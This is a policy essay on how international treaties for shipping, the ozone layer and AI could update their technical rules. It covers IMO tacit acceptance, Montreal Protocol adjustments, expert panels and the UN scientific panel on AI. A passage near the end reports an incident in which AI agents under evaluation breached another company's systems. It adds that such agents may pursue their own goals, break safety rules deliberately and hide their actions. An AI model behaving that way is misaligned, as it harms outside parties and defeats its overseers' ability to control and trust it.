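IMO has no power to enforce its conventions. Enforcement falls mainly to the flag state, the country where a ship is registered, and some flag states enforce the rules badly. Governments therefore rely on port state control, the inspection of foreign ships in port. Inspectors normally accept the certificates on board. If they have clear grounds for believing that the ship does not match its certificates, SOLAS requires them to keep it in port until it can sail without danger to the people on board.

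SOLAS itself applies only to ships that fly the flag of a party, so a country could try to attract shipowners by staying out. MARPOL and a 1978 protocol to SOLAS deal with this by requiring parties to apply the rules to ships from non-parties too, as far as necessary to give them "no more favourable treatment". A ship that trades with Rotterdam or Singapore therefore has to meet the rules wherever it is registered. The non-party state itself is not bound, which is consistent with the principle that treaties need consent.

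Inspectors in different ports also share their findings, so a ship that fails an inspection in one port is likely to get closer attention in the next. European governments set up the first regional scheme for this in Paris in 1982.

An AI treaty could include a similar rule. Each party would bar companies from offering a model to its residents, or running one in its data centres, unless the model met the treaty's standards, whether or not the developer's home state had joined. Developers that need those customers or data centres would have a reason to comply. The rule would be harder to enforce for AI than for shipping, because ships have to come into port, while people can use a model over the internet or download a copy that no inspector can detain. Checks before a model is offered or run would also come too late for dangers that arise inside the developer's laboratory, such as theft of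 the model.

### The autonomous ships code

IMO's newest code covers autonomous ships, a technology that is partly AI. In May 2026 the Maritime Safety Committee adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code), which took effect on 1 July 2026 as a voluntary instrument. It followed nearly a decade of negotiation, legal work and trials at sea, according to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). The US Coast Guard notes that the code covers remotely operated and autonomous cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, even if they have crew on board.

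The code is goal-based, so the designer chooses the equipment that will meet its requirements. The overall goal is for an autonomous or remotely controlled ship to be as safe, secure and clean as people expect a conventional ship to be. The technical chapters cover subjects such as navigation, connectivity, fire safety, and search and rescue. They follow IMO's usual pattern for goal-based rules, with a goal, the functions needed to reach it, and the performance expected of each function. In a fire chapter, for instance, the goal might be to put out a fire with nobody on board, one function might be to detect the fire, and the expected performance might be a required level of reliability in detecting it. The code also puts heavy emphasis on risk assessment, cybersecurity and the onshore centres from which operators control ships.

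On responsibility, the code is firm. A human master remains responsible for the ship at all times, though the master may be ashore.

The committee deliberately left several questions open. Governments disagreed about how far existing training and watchkeeping rules apply to remote crew. One delegation argued that nobody yet had enough experience to say whether a control centre on shore could count as an extension of the ship's bridge. The committee decided to start with general provisions in the voluntary code, add guidance once operators have some experience, and set mandatory training standards later. It also postponed a Saudi proposal on how people and automated systems interact. Other delegations raised strict liability for highly autonomous ships and the shortage of expertise in developing countries, and the Cook Islands raised the question of what will happen to seafarers who lose their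 jobs.

Answers are supposed to come from the "experience-building phase", in which governments will send IMO data on how the code works in practice. The committee is due to settle the framework for this phase at its December 2026 session. The plan is then to draft a mandatory version in 2028, adopt it by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force through a new SOLAS chapter on 1 January 2032, in line with the four-year cycle. gCaptain, a shipping news site, calls this a compressed timetable for the industry.

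A voluntary phase, like aviation's recommended practices, could test an AI rule before it became compulsory. But it would have to last months, because five and a half years would cover many generations of models. The companies that volunteer are also likely to be the careful ones, a bias that matters more for AI, so the data may be a poor guide to how careless companies would behave.

Autonomous ships must still comply with SOLAS and IMO's other mandatory rules, so the voluntary code adds to binding law. An AI treaty with only a voluntary code would have no such minimum while states gained experience with it. It would need a few binding provisions from the start, such as a duty to report incidents and a power to stop a release.

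### The Net-Zero Framework

Dangerous goods codes pass through tacit acceptance almost unnoticed, but the Net-Zero Framework, a plan to cut greenhouse gas emissions from ships, did not reach that stage.

The framework would have formed a new chapter of MARPOL's Annex VI, on air pollution. It limited the emissions per unit of energy in a ship's fuel, in two tiers that would tighten between 2028 and 2035. A ship that exceeded its limits would have to buy "remedial units", and the money would go into a fund, partly to help developing countries. Although the framework was legally an amendment to a technical annex, it was politically closer to a worldwide carbon price, and several governments doubted that it belonged in MARPOL. IMO's lawyers advised that the parties could include it if they chose to.

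In April 2025 governments approved the draft by 63 votes to 16. Many abstained, and the United States did not attend. Formal adoption required a two-thirds majority at an extraordinary session in October. Over the summer the United States campaigned hard against the draft. On 10 October three members of the US cabinet said they were considering port fees, sanctions and the exclusion of ships from American ports if it was adopted, according to S&P Global's *IMO member states delay green bunker talks by a year amid US pressure* (2025).

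At the October session, opponents proposed requiring explicit acceptance for the framework. MARPOL allows this. Amendments to an annex go through tacit acceptance unless the committee decides, when it adopts them, to require acceptance by two thirds of the parties, which together must have at least half of world tonnage. The treaty does not specify what majority the committee needs for this decision.

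*The what, why and what's next of the 2nd MEPC Extraordinary Meeting* (2025), by BIMCO, a large association of shipowners, explains why the proposal mattered so much. The draft set fixed dates, the first of them almost immediately after the sixteen months for tacit acceptance. Under explicit acceptance, the framework might have entered into force years later or never, and some duties might have applied to dates already past.

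Governments never voted on the acceptance procedure. Saudi Arabia first moved to adjourn the session for a year, and the motion passed on 17 October by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions. China, India and Panama had backed the framework in April but voted for the delay. Greece, Japan and Cyprus, all important shipowning countries, had also backed it but abstained. BIMCO stresses that the lack of a decision sets no precedent, and that tacit acceptance has been IMO's normal practice for fifty years.

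Delaying the framework was much easier than adopting it, because an adjournment needed only a simple majority while adoption needed two thirds. If the 49 governments that wanted to continue were the framework's supporters, they made up 46 per cent of those voting. The adjournment also delayed other changes to Annex VI that governments had bundled with the framework, including limits on air pollution from ships in the north-east Atlantic, though hardly anybody opposed them.

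A year later the framework was no closer to adoption. IMO's environment committee ended its session on 4 December 2026 without reconvening the extraordinary session, but it agreed on a three-page outline as the basis for a new legal text. The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the head of the US maritime regulator had again threatened sanctions, this time on the ships and cargo of states that supported the effort. Gao's *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty* (2026) reports that IMO's secretary-general, Arsenio Dominguez, defended the decision not to force a vote, arguing that a divided membership would make the rules harder to carry out.

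The outline is weaker than the original in at least two ways, according to Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026). It would replace the two tiers with a single set of limits, at least at first, and would let companies comply by investing in cleaner shipping, possibly at a profit, without paying into the fund. Governments will negotiate the text in April 2027, and the extraordinary session might resume that October. The rules would enter into force in 2029 at the earliest, with the first compliance period starting in January 2030.

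### Where tacit acceptance would help an AI treaty

Tacit acceptance solves the problem IMO had in the 1960s, when governments agreed on a rule and then failed to formally accept it. It does very little to resolve disagreement. A government that cares enough to object after adoption will usually have fought the proposal earlier. The Net-Zero Framework's opponents stopped it before adoption, without using the objection procedure.

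Many updates to an AI annex would resemble those to the dangerous goods code. If researchers found that models recognised a test, and a better version was ready, few governments would have reason to defend the old one. The replacement could take effect unless enough states objected, although IMO's minimum periods would have to be far shorter. A rule that kept a leading company's newest model off the market would be more like the carbon price. The company's home government could vote against it, threaten others into doing the same, or ask for an adjournment, and no formula for counting objections would help.

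The framework's history suggests drafting precautions for an AI treaty. The treaty should fix the acceptance procedure for each kind of rule in advance, so that opponents can't reopen it on the day of the vote. Governments should vote on routine updates separately from contested ones. It would be better to set deadlines as a number of days after entry into force, so that a delay doesn't require redrafting the text.

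A bad amendment, such as one that quietly lowers a pass mark, can also take effect because too few states object. The treaty could require explicit acceptance for any amendment that weakens a safeguard, though parties would sometimes disagree about whether a new test was weaker or merely different.

### What could replace tonnage

Tonnage gives extra weight to the states whose fleets have to follow the rules. It is also easy to measure, because governments already register ships by size. No figure for AI is both as easy to measure and as good a guide to which states would have to carry out the rules.

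| Possible weight | Who would gain | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| AI computing power on a state's territory | The United States, then China | One state could have a veto by itself, and companies can build data centres abroad |
| Number of developers above a compute threshold | The same two states | Companies can split up or move their headquarters |
| Number of people using AI systems | Populous states such as India | Nobody has an agreed way to count users |
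| One vote for each state | Small states | A majority could adopt rules that no state with a leading developer accepts |

Computing power is probably the best of these, since inspectors can count chips. But the United States very likely has more than half of the world's AI computing power, so a 50 per cent threshold would let it block any amendment alone. No single ship register has a share close to that. Negotiators could cap each state's share, or let objections block an amendment only if they come from at least four states that together have half the computing power.

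A cap would achieve less than it seems to, because under the shipping formula a state that objects is not bound anyway. When a small flag state opts out of a SOLAS amendment, most of the world's ships still have to comply, and foreign inspectors can deal with the rest. If the United States opted out of an AI amendment, the rule would bind everyone else but would not cover many of the models it was written for.

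## The ozone treaty: votes that bind every party

The Montreal Protocol is a 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, the part of the upper atmosphere that absorbs harmful ultraviolet light. Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers once used in refrigerators, spray cans and foam, destroy ozone. The protocol limits how much of CFCs and similar chemicals each of its 198 parties may make and use. The parties can tighten the limits on a chemical the treaty already lists through an "adjustment", which binds every party without ratification. A government can opt out of a new shipping rule by objecting to it, but it cannot opt out of an adjustment.

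Lawyers regard this power as unusual. Fitzmaurice (2023), in *Statute and Functions of the Conference of the Parties to a Treaty*, thinks article 2(9) of the Montreal Protocol may be the only explicit power of its kind in an environmental treaty, and calls such powers "international legislation". The few procedures in Bélanger and Morin's collection that could bind an unwilling state mostly concern minor matters, whereas an adjustment under the protocol can close down an industry.

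### How an adjustment works

The current rules are in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, published by the UN office that serves the protocol. Paragraph 9 lets the parties change three kinds of numbers:

- the ozone-depleting potential of a listed chemical, which measures how much ozone it destroys, weight for weight, compared with a standard CFC;
- the global warming potential of certain listed chemicals;
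- the limits on producing and consuming listed chemicals, including their amounts, scope and dates.

A country's "consumption" is what it produces plus what it imports, minus what it exports. The protocol multiplies each quantity by the chemical's ozone-depleting potential, so a country can meet a limit for a group of chemicals with any mix of them.

The parties have to base an adjustment on assessments by the protocol's scientific and technical panels. The secretariat sends out the proposal at least six months before the meeting that will consider it. At the meeting, the parties must make "every effort" to reach consensus and may vote only as a last resort. The UN Secretary-General then notifies all parties, and the adjustment takes effect six months after the notice unless the decision sets another date.

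The parties adopted the last adjustment in Quito on 9 November 2018, the notice went out on 21 December, and the adjustment entered into force on 21 June 2019, according to the United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018). Including the six months' notice before the meeting, the process took at least thirteen months.

A party that opposed the adjustment has no right to opt out. It can leave the protocol, but withdrawal takes a year, so the adjustment would normally bind it before it left. The protocol allows any party to adopt stricter measures at home.

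### From weighted votes to a double majority

The rule for the last-resort vote has changed once. The Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, as agreed in 1987, required an adjustment to win the support of two thirds of the parties present and voting, together representing at least half of the parties' total consumption of the controlled chemicals. Like the tonnage rule in shipping, this favoured the countries with the most at stake in the industry, which were then mostly rich.

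The London Amendment replaced the consumption test in 1990 (Ozone Secretariat, *Annex II*, 1990). An adjustment still needs two thirds of the votes, but these must now include a majority of the developing countries voting and a majority of the other parties voting. For this purpose, a developing country is one whose consumption per head was below a set level.

If 110 developing countries and 40 other parties vote, an adjustment needs at least 100 of the 150 votes, including at least 56 from developing countries and 21 from the others.

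- **All 110 developing countries and 20 others vote in favour.** The adjustment fails despite having 130 votes, because 20 is only half of 40.
- **All 40 others and 60 developing countries vote in favour.** The adjustment passes with exactly 100 votes, and the 50 developing countries that opposed it must comply.

The old rule would also have caused a problem later if the parties had weighted votes by current consumption. Countries that gave up CFCs would have lost influence to countries that kept using them, and by the late 1990s the countries with the most left to cut could have blocked every further cut. Weighting votes in an AI agreement by computing power would likewise shift influence from states that held back their developers to states that did not.

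### Has anyone ever lost a vote?

The parties have apparently never held a vote under article 2(9). Fitzmaurice writes that the article "has never been used", which seems to refer only to the vote, since the parties have adopted adjustments under the article at seven meetings. If so, they have always reached consensus, and nobody knows how a large country would react to being outvoted.

Fitzmaurice suggests that the mere possibility of a vote may help the parties reach consensus. This is plausible, because a government that expects to lose a vote has a reason to settle for a concession. But it is hard to prove, since the parties might have agreed anyway on chemicals they could replace.

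A voting rule like the one governments accepted in 1987 might be much harder to get today. At talks on a plastics treaty in 2023, Saudi Arabia, with support from Iran, India, Brazil and China, challenged a rule that allowed a two-thirds vote when consensus failed. Negotiators spent two of their five days on the dispute and left it unresolved, according to Dialogue Earth, an environmental news site.

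### From halving CFCs to banning them

The protocol began with a modest plan for the five main CFCs. Each party had to hold its consumption at the 1986 level from July 1989, then cut it to 80 per cent of that level from July 1993 and 50 per cent from July 1998. Producers faced similar limits on output, with some extra production allowed to supply developing countries.

Two adjustments turned this into a ban. The Ozone Secretariat's *Annex I* (1990), agreed in London, and *Annex I* (1992), agreed in Copenhagen, set the new dates.

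| Limit, as a share of 1986 consumption | 1987 text | After the 1990 adjustment | After the 1992 adjustment |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | July 1989 | July 1989 | July 1989 |
| 80% | July 1993 | Dropped | – |
| 50% | July 1998 | January 1995 | Dropped |
| 25% | – | – | January 1994 |
| 15% | – | January 1997 | Dropped |
| 0% | – | January 2000 | January 1996 |

Under the 1987 rules, a country could expect to halve its CFC use by 1999. Under the 1992 rules, it had to stop by 1996, except for uses that the parties agreed were essential. No parliament had to ratify the 1990 or 1992 changes. The 1990 adjustment dates from 29 June 1990 and entered into force on 7 March 1991, according to the Marine Mammal Commission's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol on Substances That Deplete the Ozone Layer* (1990).

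The 1990 adjustment kept the yearly limit at 100 per cent of the 1986 level while the parties moved from accounting years that began in July to calendar years. It set the limit for the transition at 150 per cent because that period, from July 1991 to December 1992, lasted eighteen months. The adjustment also required the parties to review the schedule in 1992 with the aim of speeding it up, which they did.

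Under the 1987 protocol, the 50 per cent cut would apply automatically unless two thirds of the parties voting, representing at least two thirds of total consumption, decided otherwise. Adding a further cut required support from parties representing only half of total consumption, so it was harder to stop the planned cut than to add a new one.

### Seven rounds in 28 years

The Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol* lists adjustments from seven meetings, the last of them in 2018.

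| Meeting | Main changes |
|---|---|
| London, 1990 | Set a phase-out of CFCs and halons (chemicals for fighting fires) by 2000 |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Moved the end of halons to 1994 and of CFCs to 1996 |
| Vienna, 1995 | Set limits for developing countries on methyl bromide, a farm fumigant, and on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), a milder substitute for CFCs |
| Montreal, 1997 | Brought forward the end of methyl bromide |
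| Beijing, 1999 | Reduced the extra production allowed for developing countries' needs |
| Montreal, 2007 | Brought forward the end of HCFCs |
| Quito, 2018 | Allowed some remaining uses of HCFCs |

In 1995 the parties also lowered the ozone-depleting potential of methyl bromide from 0.7 to 0.6, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments agreed at the Seventh Meeting of the Parties*. They could use a new scientific estimate to change what the law counted without rewriting the limits.

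The 2007 adjustment, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Annex III* (2007), is more typical of a mature treaty. It required developed countries to cut HCFCs to 25 per cent of their baseline from 2010, 10 per cent from 2015 and zero from 2020. It required developing countries to freeze them in 2013 and then cut them to 90 per cent in 2015, 65 per cent in 2020, 32.5 per cent in 2025 and zero in 2030. Both groups may use small amounts for another ten years to service existing refrigeration and air conditioning.

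The 2018 adjustment showed that the procedure can loosen rules as well as tighten them. It made small exceptions, extending the servicing allowance to existing fire protection equipment and allowing HCFCs as solvents for making rocket engines and in sprays for treating burns.

### A new chemical needs an amendment

The parties cannot use an adjustment to control a chemical that the protocol does not yet list. They have to add it by amendment, which requires ratification, and later adjustments to the controls on that chemical bind only the parties that have ratified the amendment. The 1992 adjustments to the controls on the original CFCs and halons therefore applied to every party, while that year's adjustments for chemicals added in London applied only to parties to the London Amendment.

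The 1987 text was less clear about whether a majority could add chemicals for every party. One clause suggested that it could, because it said a decision to add a substance would "become effective" after a two-thirds vote, but the same paragraph also required the ordinary amendment procedure. The parties deleted the clause in 1990.

The Kigali Amendment is an example of the slower route. It covers hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which industry adopted to replace CFCs and HCFCs. HFCs do not destroy ozone, but many are powerful greenhouse gases. The parties reached agreement on 15 October 2016 after seven years of negotiations, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Kigali Amendment* (2026). The text in the UK government's *Kigali Amendment to the Montreal Protocol* (2024) refers to the amendment procedure of the protocol's parent treaty, the Vienna Convention for the Protection of the Ozone Layer.

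Kigali needed only 20 ratifications and entered into force on 1 January 2019, a little over two years after its adoption. This was much faster than the ICAO amendments, which needed 128. But the low threshold brought an early start only for the countries that had ratified. There were 58 of them shortly before the Quito meeting in November 2018 (Cooling Post's *Kigali ratifiers climbs to 58*). Liberia became the hundredth in July 2020. The total reached 160 on 1 November 2024 (Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVI/21* (2024)) and 169 a year later (Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXXVII/17* (2025)).

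In late 2024 the Ozone Secretariat urged the remaining parties to ratify by the amendment's tenth anniversary in October 2026. As of 18 November 2026, 176 parties had ratified and 22 had not, including Iran, Iraq, Kazakhstan, Qatar and Ukraine, according to allAfrica's *Rwanda* (2026). An adjustment would have bound all 198 parties within about eight months of its adoption.

The delay did less harm than it might have, because most large economies joined and global HFC production and consumption have fallen since 2023. An AI treaty could copy the low threshold if it also had a clause like the one Japan proposed for plastic explosives, which required some of the main producers to ratify.

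### Why governments could accept being outvoted

Several parts of the protocol limited how much a vote could hurt a state that had given up its right to object.

**Measurement.** Factories make the chemicals in tonnes, and customs officers can count what crosses a border. Each party reports its production, imports and exports every year, so governments can debate a limit without disputing what it means. Scientists can check these reports independently by measuring the gases in the air. In November 2026 the parties discussed a persistent gap between reported and observed emissions of HFC-23, a very potent greenhouse gas, according to the Ozone Secretariat. The measurements have not settled the cause of the gap. The parties asked for more analysis and encouraged voluntary data sharing.

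The parties can allow "essential" uses of CFCs and "critical" uses of methyl bromide. A zero limit would have been much harder to accept if, without an exemption, it had stopped the production of asthma inhalers. Treatments for quarantine and before shipping do not count towards the methyl bromide limits. *The Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (Ozone Secretariat) leaves it to the parties to agree which uses are critical. These decisions have less legal force than the schedule, at least in the United States, where a court refused to treat them as enforceable domestic law.

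Developing countries that used less than 0.3 kilograms of the original chemicals per person could delay compliance for ten years, because rich countries had caused most of the damage. The delay also let poorer countries wait until replacements were cheaper.

The London Amendment created a Multilateral Fund to meet developing countries' agreed extra costs of compliance. If the money is inadequate, a developing country can notify the secretariat that it cannot comply. The parties must then consider the case, and nobody can start non-compliance proceedings over it in the meantime. In November 2026 the parties agreed on $695 million for 2027 to 2029, with $360 million in new money and the rest left over from earlier years.

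**Trade limits.** From 1990, parties had to ban imports of the original chemicals from non-parties, and from 1993 they had to ban exports to them. A state that stayed out therefore could not sell these chemicals to the main markets or buy them from the main producers. The London Amendment also treats a state as a non-party for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted, which puts pressure on states to ratify amendments. The Kigali Amendment's trade ban does not begin until 2033, which may be one reason the last 22 parties have been slow to ratify it.

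### An adjustable limit for AI

Adjustments would suit any part of an AI treaty that is a number on an agreed scale, such as a compute threshold, the deadline for reporting an incident or the date a duty begins. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke 2026) contains the closest proposal to this. It considers a treaty that caps the computation used to train a model, with the parties raising the cap in steps as they meet agreed conditions. Raising it far enough would in effect end the agreement.

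The protocol's timetable would be too slow for a cap on computation. If, for illustration, better methods let developers get three times as much capability from the same computation each year, the cap would have to fall by two thirds a year to hold capability steady. If an adjustment took thirteen months from proposal to entry into force, a cap that was right when proposed would be more than three times too high when it took effect.

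An AI treaty could instead schedule the cuts in advance, as the 1987 text did. The threshold might fall by a fixed share every January unless a large majority voted to stop it. If governments could not agree, the rule would tighten by default. The treaty should also require a larger majority to raise the cap than to lower it, because a cap that is too loose could allow a single model to do irreversible harm, whereas an ozone limit that is slightly too loose for a year lets some extra gas escape.

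The double majority would need more thought for AI, because one of the two groups could be very small. An AI version might require a majority of the states with leading developers and a majority of the rest. If there were two leading states, each would have a veto. If there were six, four could outvote the other two, but those two might be the United States and China. The ozone negotiators did not face this problem because they had dozens of countries in each group.

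An adjustment can do little to improve a safety case. Governments can set a limit of 15 per cent by vote, but if they vote that an argument for a model's safety is sound, the model may still be dangerous. Finke describes the difficulty as a trade-off between accuracy and verifiability. A condition for relaxing the cap should track the real risk, but research progress is hard to establish beyond dispute. A fixed date is easy to verify, but AI may not have become any safer by then.

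The ozone parties do make some judgements of this kind, because to exempt a use they have to decide whether the alternatives are good enough. But if they are wrong about a burn spray, the harm is limited and they can correct the mistake at a later meeting. The protocol also has an agreed figure for the damage a kilogram of each chemical does. Nobody has a comparable figure for the danger of an AI model per unit of computation, so a vote on an AI limit would rest on much weaker evidence.

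### What would count as a substitute?

The strongest objection to the ozone analogy is that CFCs had substitutes. Once manufacturers could provide the same refrigeration with another gas, governments could ban CFCs without asking the public to give up much. Many uses of HFCs also had substitutes, though not all did. Some aircraft fire extinguishers still lack a fully workable alternative.

Critics who doubt that the protocol is a good model for other problems add that CFC producers could make money from the replacements, so a ban created a market for the companies it regulated. Methyl bromide supports their argument, because strawberry and tomato growers had less attractive alternatives and the parties delayed its phase-out. On this view, voting rules deserve only part of the credit for ending CFCs and would have achieved less against a chemical that industry wanted to keep.

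Finke surveys the Montreal Protocol alongside arms control treaties and the Paris Agreement because AI poses a risk of extinction, as nuclear and biological weapons do, and restraining it has short-term economic costs, as environmental regulation does. This supports using the protocol as a guide to sharing costs, but it does not show that developers could replace a dangerous model as easily as refrigerator makers replaced ozone-depleting gases.

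AI models have some partial substitutes. A hospital can read scans with a specialised system instead of the most capable general model. Many office tasks need only a smaller model, and a company can add filters to a model that would otherwise help people make weapons. If regulators restricted only the most capable general systems, users could keep many of the benefits, and developers could compete to sell the alternatives.

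These substitutes fail where the useful ability is also the dangerous one. A model that finds flaws in software can help defenders repair them and attackers exploit them. A government that wants the best system for military planning will not accept a weaker one as equivalent, particularly if it suspects a rival has kept the stronger one. The replacement would have to be equally capable and demonstrably safer. Finke discusses one attempt to develop such a replacement, an agenda by Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro for AI systems with mathematical proofs that they meet safety requirements. If it worked for the most capable models, it would come close to what the new refrigerants did for cooling, but it is still a research agenda.

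Some of the protocol's other supports would work better for AI than others. Inspectors can count chips, but no instrument can detect a secret training run from the other side of the world the way air monitors can detect banned gases. Parties could refuse to sell advanced chips to non-parties, which would put real pressure on most countries but much less on those that control the supply. A fund could give poorer states a reason to join by paying for assessors and access to AI. It would do little to persuade the richest companies' home governments, whose main fear would be losing their lead.

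Parties also need to monitor substitutes. Industry replaced CFCs with HFCs to protect the ozone layer, but HFCs warm the climate, and governments then spent seven years negotiating an amendment to limit them. A limit on large training runs could similarly push developers towards methods outside the treaty's scope, much as attackers switched away from plastic explosives, and an adjustment could not cover those methods.

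## Who decides that the state of the art has moved

Before governments can vote to tighten a limit, someone has to tell them that the current one is out of date. ICAO leaves this judgment mostly to panels of specialists nominated by states. The Montreal Protocol has a more formal system, with compulsory reviews, standing expert panels and written rules on who may serve. AI now has international advisory bodies too, but governments are free to ignore their findings.

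### A compulsory review every four years

Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 6*, the parties to the Montreal Protocol have had to assess its limits at least every four years since 1990, using the available scientific, environmental, technical and economic information. They must convene expert panels at least a year before each assessment, and the panels have a year to report. Because the deadline is fixed, a government that benefits from the current limits cannot keep the subject off the agenda.

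Article 6 requires the parties only to assess the limits, so they can leave a limit unchanged even when the panels' evidence supports changing it. If they do adjust a limit, they must base the change on the assessments.

In 1989 the parties endorsed four panels, on atmospheric science, environmental effects, technology and economics. They merged the technology and economics panels in 1990 to form the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), according to the Ozone Secretariat. The panels have sometimes reported sooner than the protocol requires. *Assessment Panels*, an archived history of the system, lists major reports in 1989, 1991, 1994, 1998 and 2002. In 1992 the parties also asked TEAP to report every year on progress in replacing the controlled chemicals (Ozone Secretariat, *Decision IV/13*).

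### From the panels' reports to the ban on CFCs

For the first review, the parties told a working group to combine the four panels' reports and draft recommendations. According to the Ozone Secretariat, it had to send the result to every government at least eight months before the parties' second meeting. A paper from the secretariat for the same review estimated that a 1 per cent loss of ozone might cause a 3 per cent rise in non-melanoma skin cancer. At the second meeting, in London in June 1990, the parties replaced the planned 50 per cent cut in CFCs with a complete phase-out by 2000.

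The panels reported again in November and December 1991. A year later, in Copenhagen, the parties formally noted those reports and brought the CFC phase-out forward to 1996.

The reports may not have caused either decision, since chemical companies were already developing replacements and the discovery of the Antarctic ozone hole had alarmed the public. But the reports gave governments a common estimate of the harm and of what industry could do without, so they argued mainly about dates.

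An AI treaty could also separate the question of harm from the question of what industry can do. One group of experts would judge whether a test or safeguard still works, and another would look for something better. If a single group did both, it might put off announcing that a test had failed until it had a replacement, and developers would keep using the failed test in the meantime.

### Industry experts and conflicts of interest

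TEAP has about 18 to 22 members, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Terms of reference of the Technology and Economic Assessment Panel*, and about half of them are meant to come from developing countries. Governments nominate the members, and the meeting of the parties appoints them for up to four years at a time. Many also co-chair one of the panel's technical committees, which have about 20 members each. TEAP can set up a temporary group for a narrower question, normally for no more than a year.

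Members serve as individuals and may not take instructions from governments or companies. They present technical and economic information but do not recommend policy. They write their reports by consensus and must include minority views. TEAP can attach comments to a committee's report but can change it only to make corrections agreed with the committee's co-chairs.

The people who know whether a factory can do without a chemical often work for companies that make or use it. Takeshi Eriguchi, who co-chairs the committee on medical and chemical uses, is a senior manager at AGC, a Japanese company that makes HCFCs, HFCs and some of their newer substitutes. Eriguchi disclosed this in a declaration of interests, which the Ozone Secretariat publishes in *Medical and Chemical TOC Members*.

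The parties adopted the present rules on conflicts of interest in November 2012, according to InforMEA's *Decision XXIV/8* (2012), an entry in a UN database of environmental treaties. A conflict is a current interest that a reasonable person would expect to significantly impair a member's objectivity or give someone an unfair advantage. A strong opinion does not count as a conflict. Every year, members must declare relevant jobs, shares, patents and paid research, along with whoever pays for their work on the panel. They have 30 days to report a material change.

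A member may withhold commercially confidential information from the declaration, but must say so and then stay out of all discussions and decisions on related topics. If consultation doesn't settle a dispute over a conflict of interest, three quarters of TEAP, not counting the member concerned, can exclude that member from a defined area of work. On a panel of 20, this takes 15 of the other 19 members, so five can block it. An excluded member may still answer the panel's questions.

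These rules would need changes for AI. Nearly everything a leading developer knows about its unreleased models is commercially confidential, so the rule on withheld information could exclude its staff from the topics they know best. It would be better to treat these employees as witnesses, who answer questions but do not help decide the findings.

The ozone rules also do not cover possible future interests, such as the possibility that an assessor will apply for a job. AI companies can offer assessors far more than governments pay, so an AI body should require a waiting period before assessors join a company whose models they have judged.

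Companies' incentives differ too. A finding that industry could do without a chemical at least helped the companies that made substitutes for it. If an AI panel found that no existing method was adequate, every leading developer could lose sales. Experts from rival companies might therefore agree that the methods they all use are good enough, even if they readily criticise each other's models.

### The UN's scientific panel on AI

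The nearest AI equivalent is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the UN General Assembly created in August 2025. The Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025) gives the panel 40 members, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. No more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation. The panel reviews existing research and publishes one report a year, with shorter briefs when it sees fit. Its reports must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive", and it may not cover military AI.

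The UN General Assembly appointed the panel's members in February 2026 by 117 votes to 2, with the United States and Paraguay against, according to Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026). The Philippine newspaper Inquirer quoted an American delegate: "We will not cede authority over AI to international bodies". Two Americans nevertheless sit on the panel, as do two Chinese members. Its co-chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist.

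The panel has worked quickly. It first met in March and released its preliminary report on 1 July, and governments discussed the report in Geneva that month. The first full report is due in 2027.

In September 2026, the UN Scientific Panel on AI published a brief on an incident that summer, in which AI agents under evaluation at OpenAI breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The panel's announcement, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), gives two interpretations of the incident. The "default" one is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity and that safeguards are advancing more slowly than capabilities. The more serious one is that today's training methods may produce agents that pursue their own goals, break safety rules on purpose and hide what they have done. The announcement adds that "the traditional model of safeguarding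 is unravelling".

A finding like this could start a revision under a treaty with an updating procedure, but currently no government has to respond. The panel reports to the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, an annual UN meeting of up to two days, and the United Nations states that the dialogue "is not a regulatory or enforcement body". In 2027 the dialogue's co-chairs will try to get governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities. The General Assembly may decide whether the panel should continue during its 82nd session, which starts that September.

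The panel's independence is in dispute. Four of its 40 members work mainly for large American technology companies. A June 2025 draft of the resolution (United Nations, 2025) only encouraged candidates to disclose conflicts of interest, but the final text requires disclosure at nomination and while they serve. The resolution still has no procedure for excluding a member from a topic, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* notes that it doesn't explain how the panel's working rules should be made.

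Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed AI companies it assessed. Tech Policy Press' *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence* argues more narrowly that, without an account of how the panel chose and ranked its topics, readers cannot tell whether a topic is prominent because it matters or because of who sits on the panel. It does not question the integrity of the members whose interests it discusses.

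Governments also disagreed about their own role. According to the Council on Foreign Relations, developing countries wanted a limited say in how the panel works, and richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. On the UN's climate panel, governments help define the questions and approve the summaries. This makes the findings harder to disown, but each cycle takes six to seven years. TEAP's arrangement seems the best of these for an AI treaty, because governments ask the questions and appoint the experts but don't edit their answers.

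### The International AI Safety Report and the government institutes

Bengio also leads the *International AI Safety Report*, which reviews research on the risks of general-purpose AI and ways to reduce them. The 30 countries at the 2023 AI summit at Bletchley Park in Britain commissioned it. A group of 96 experts published the first edition in January 2025 and an update that October, according to Kris Yotam's wiki entry on the report. A second full edition followed in 2026.

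The report informs discussion at the AI summits, but governments have no obligation to act on it. The UN panel's preliminary report cites the 2026 edition several times, so agreement between the two is weaker confirmation than agreement between independent reports would be.

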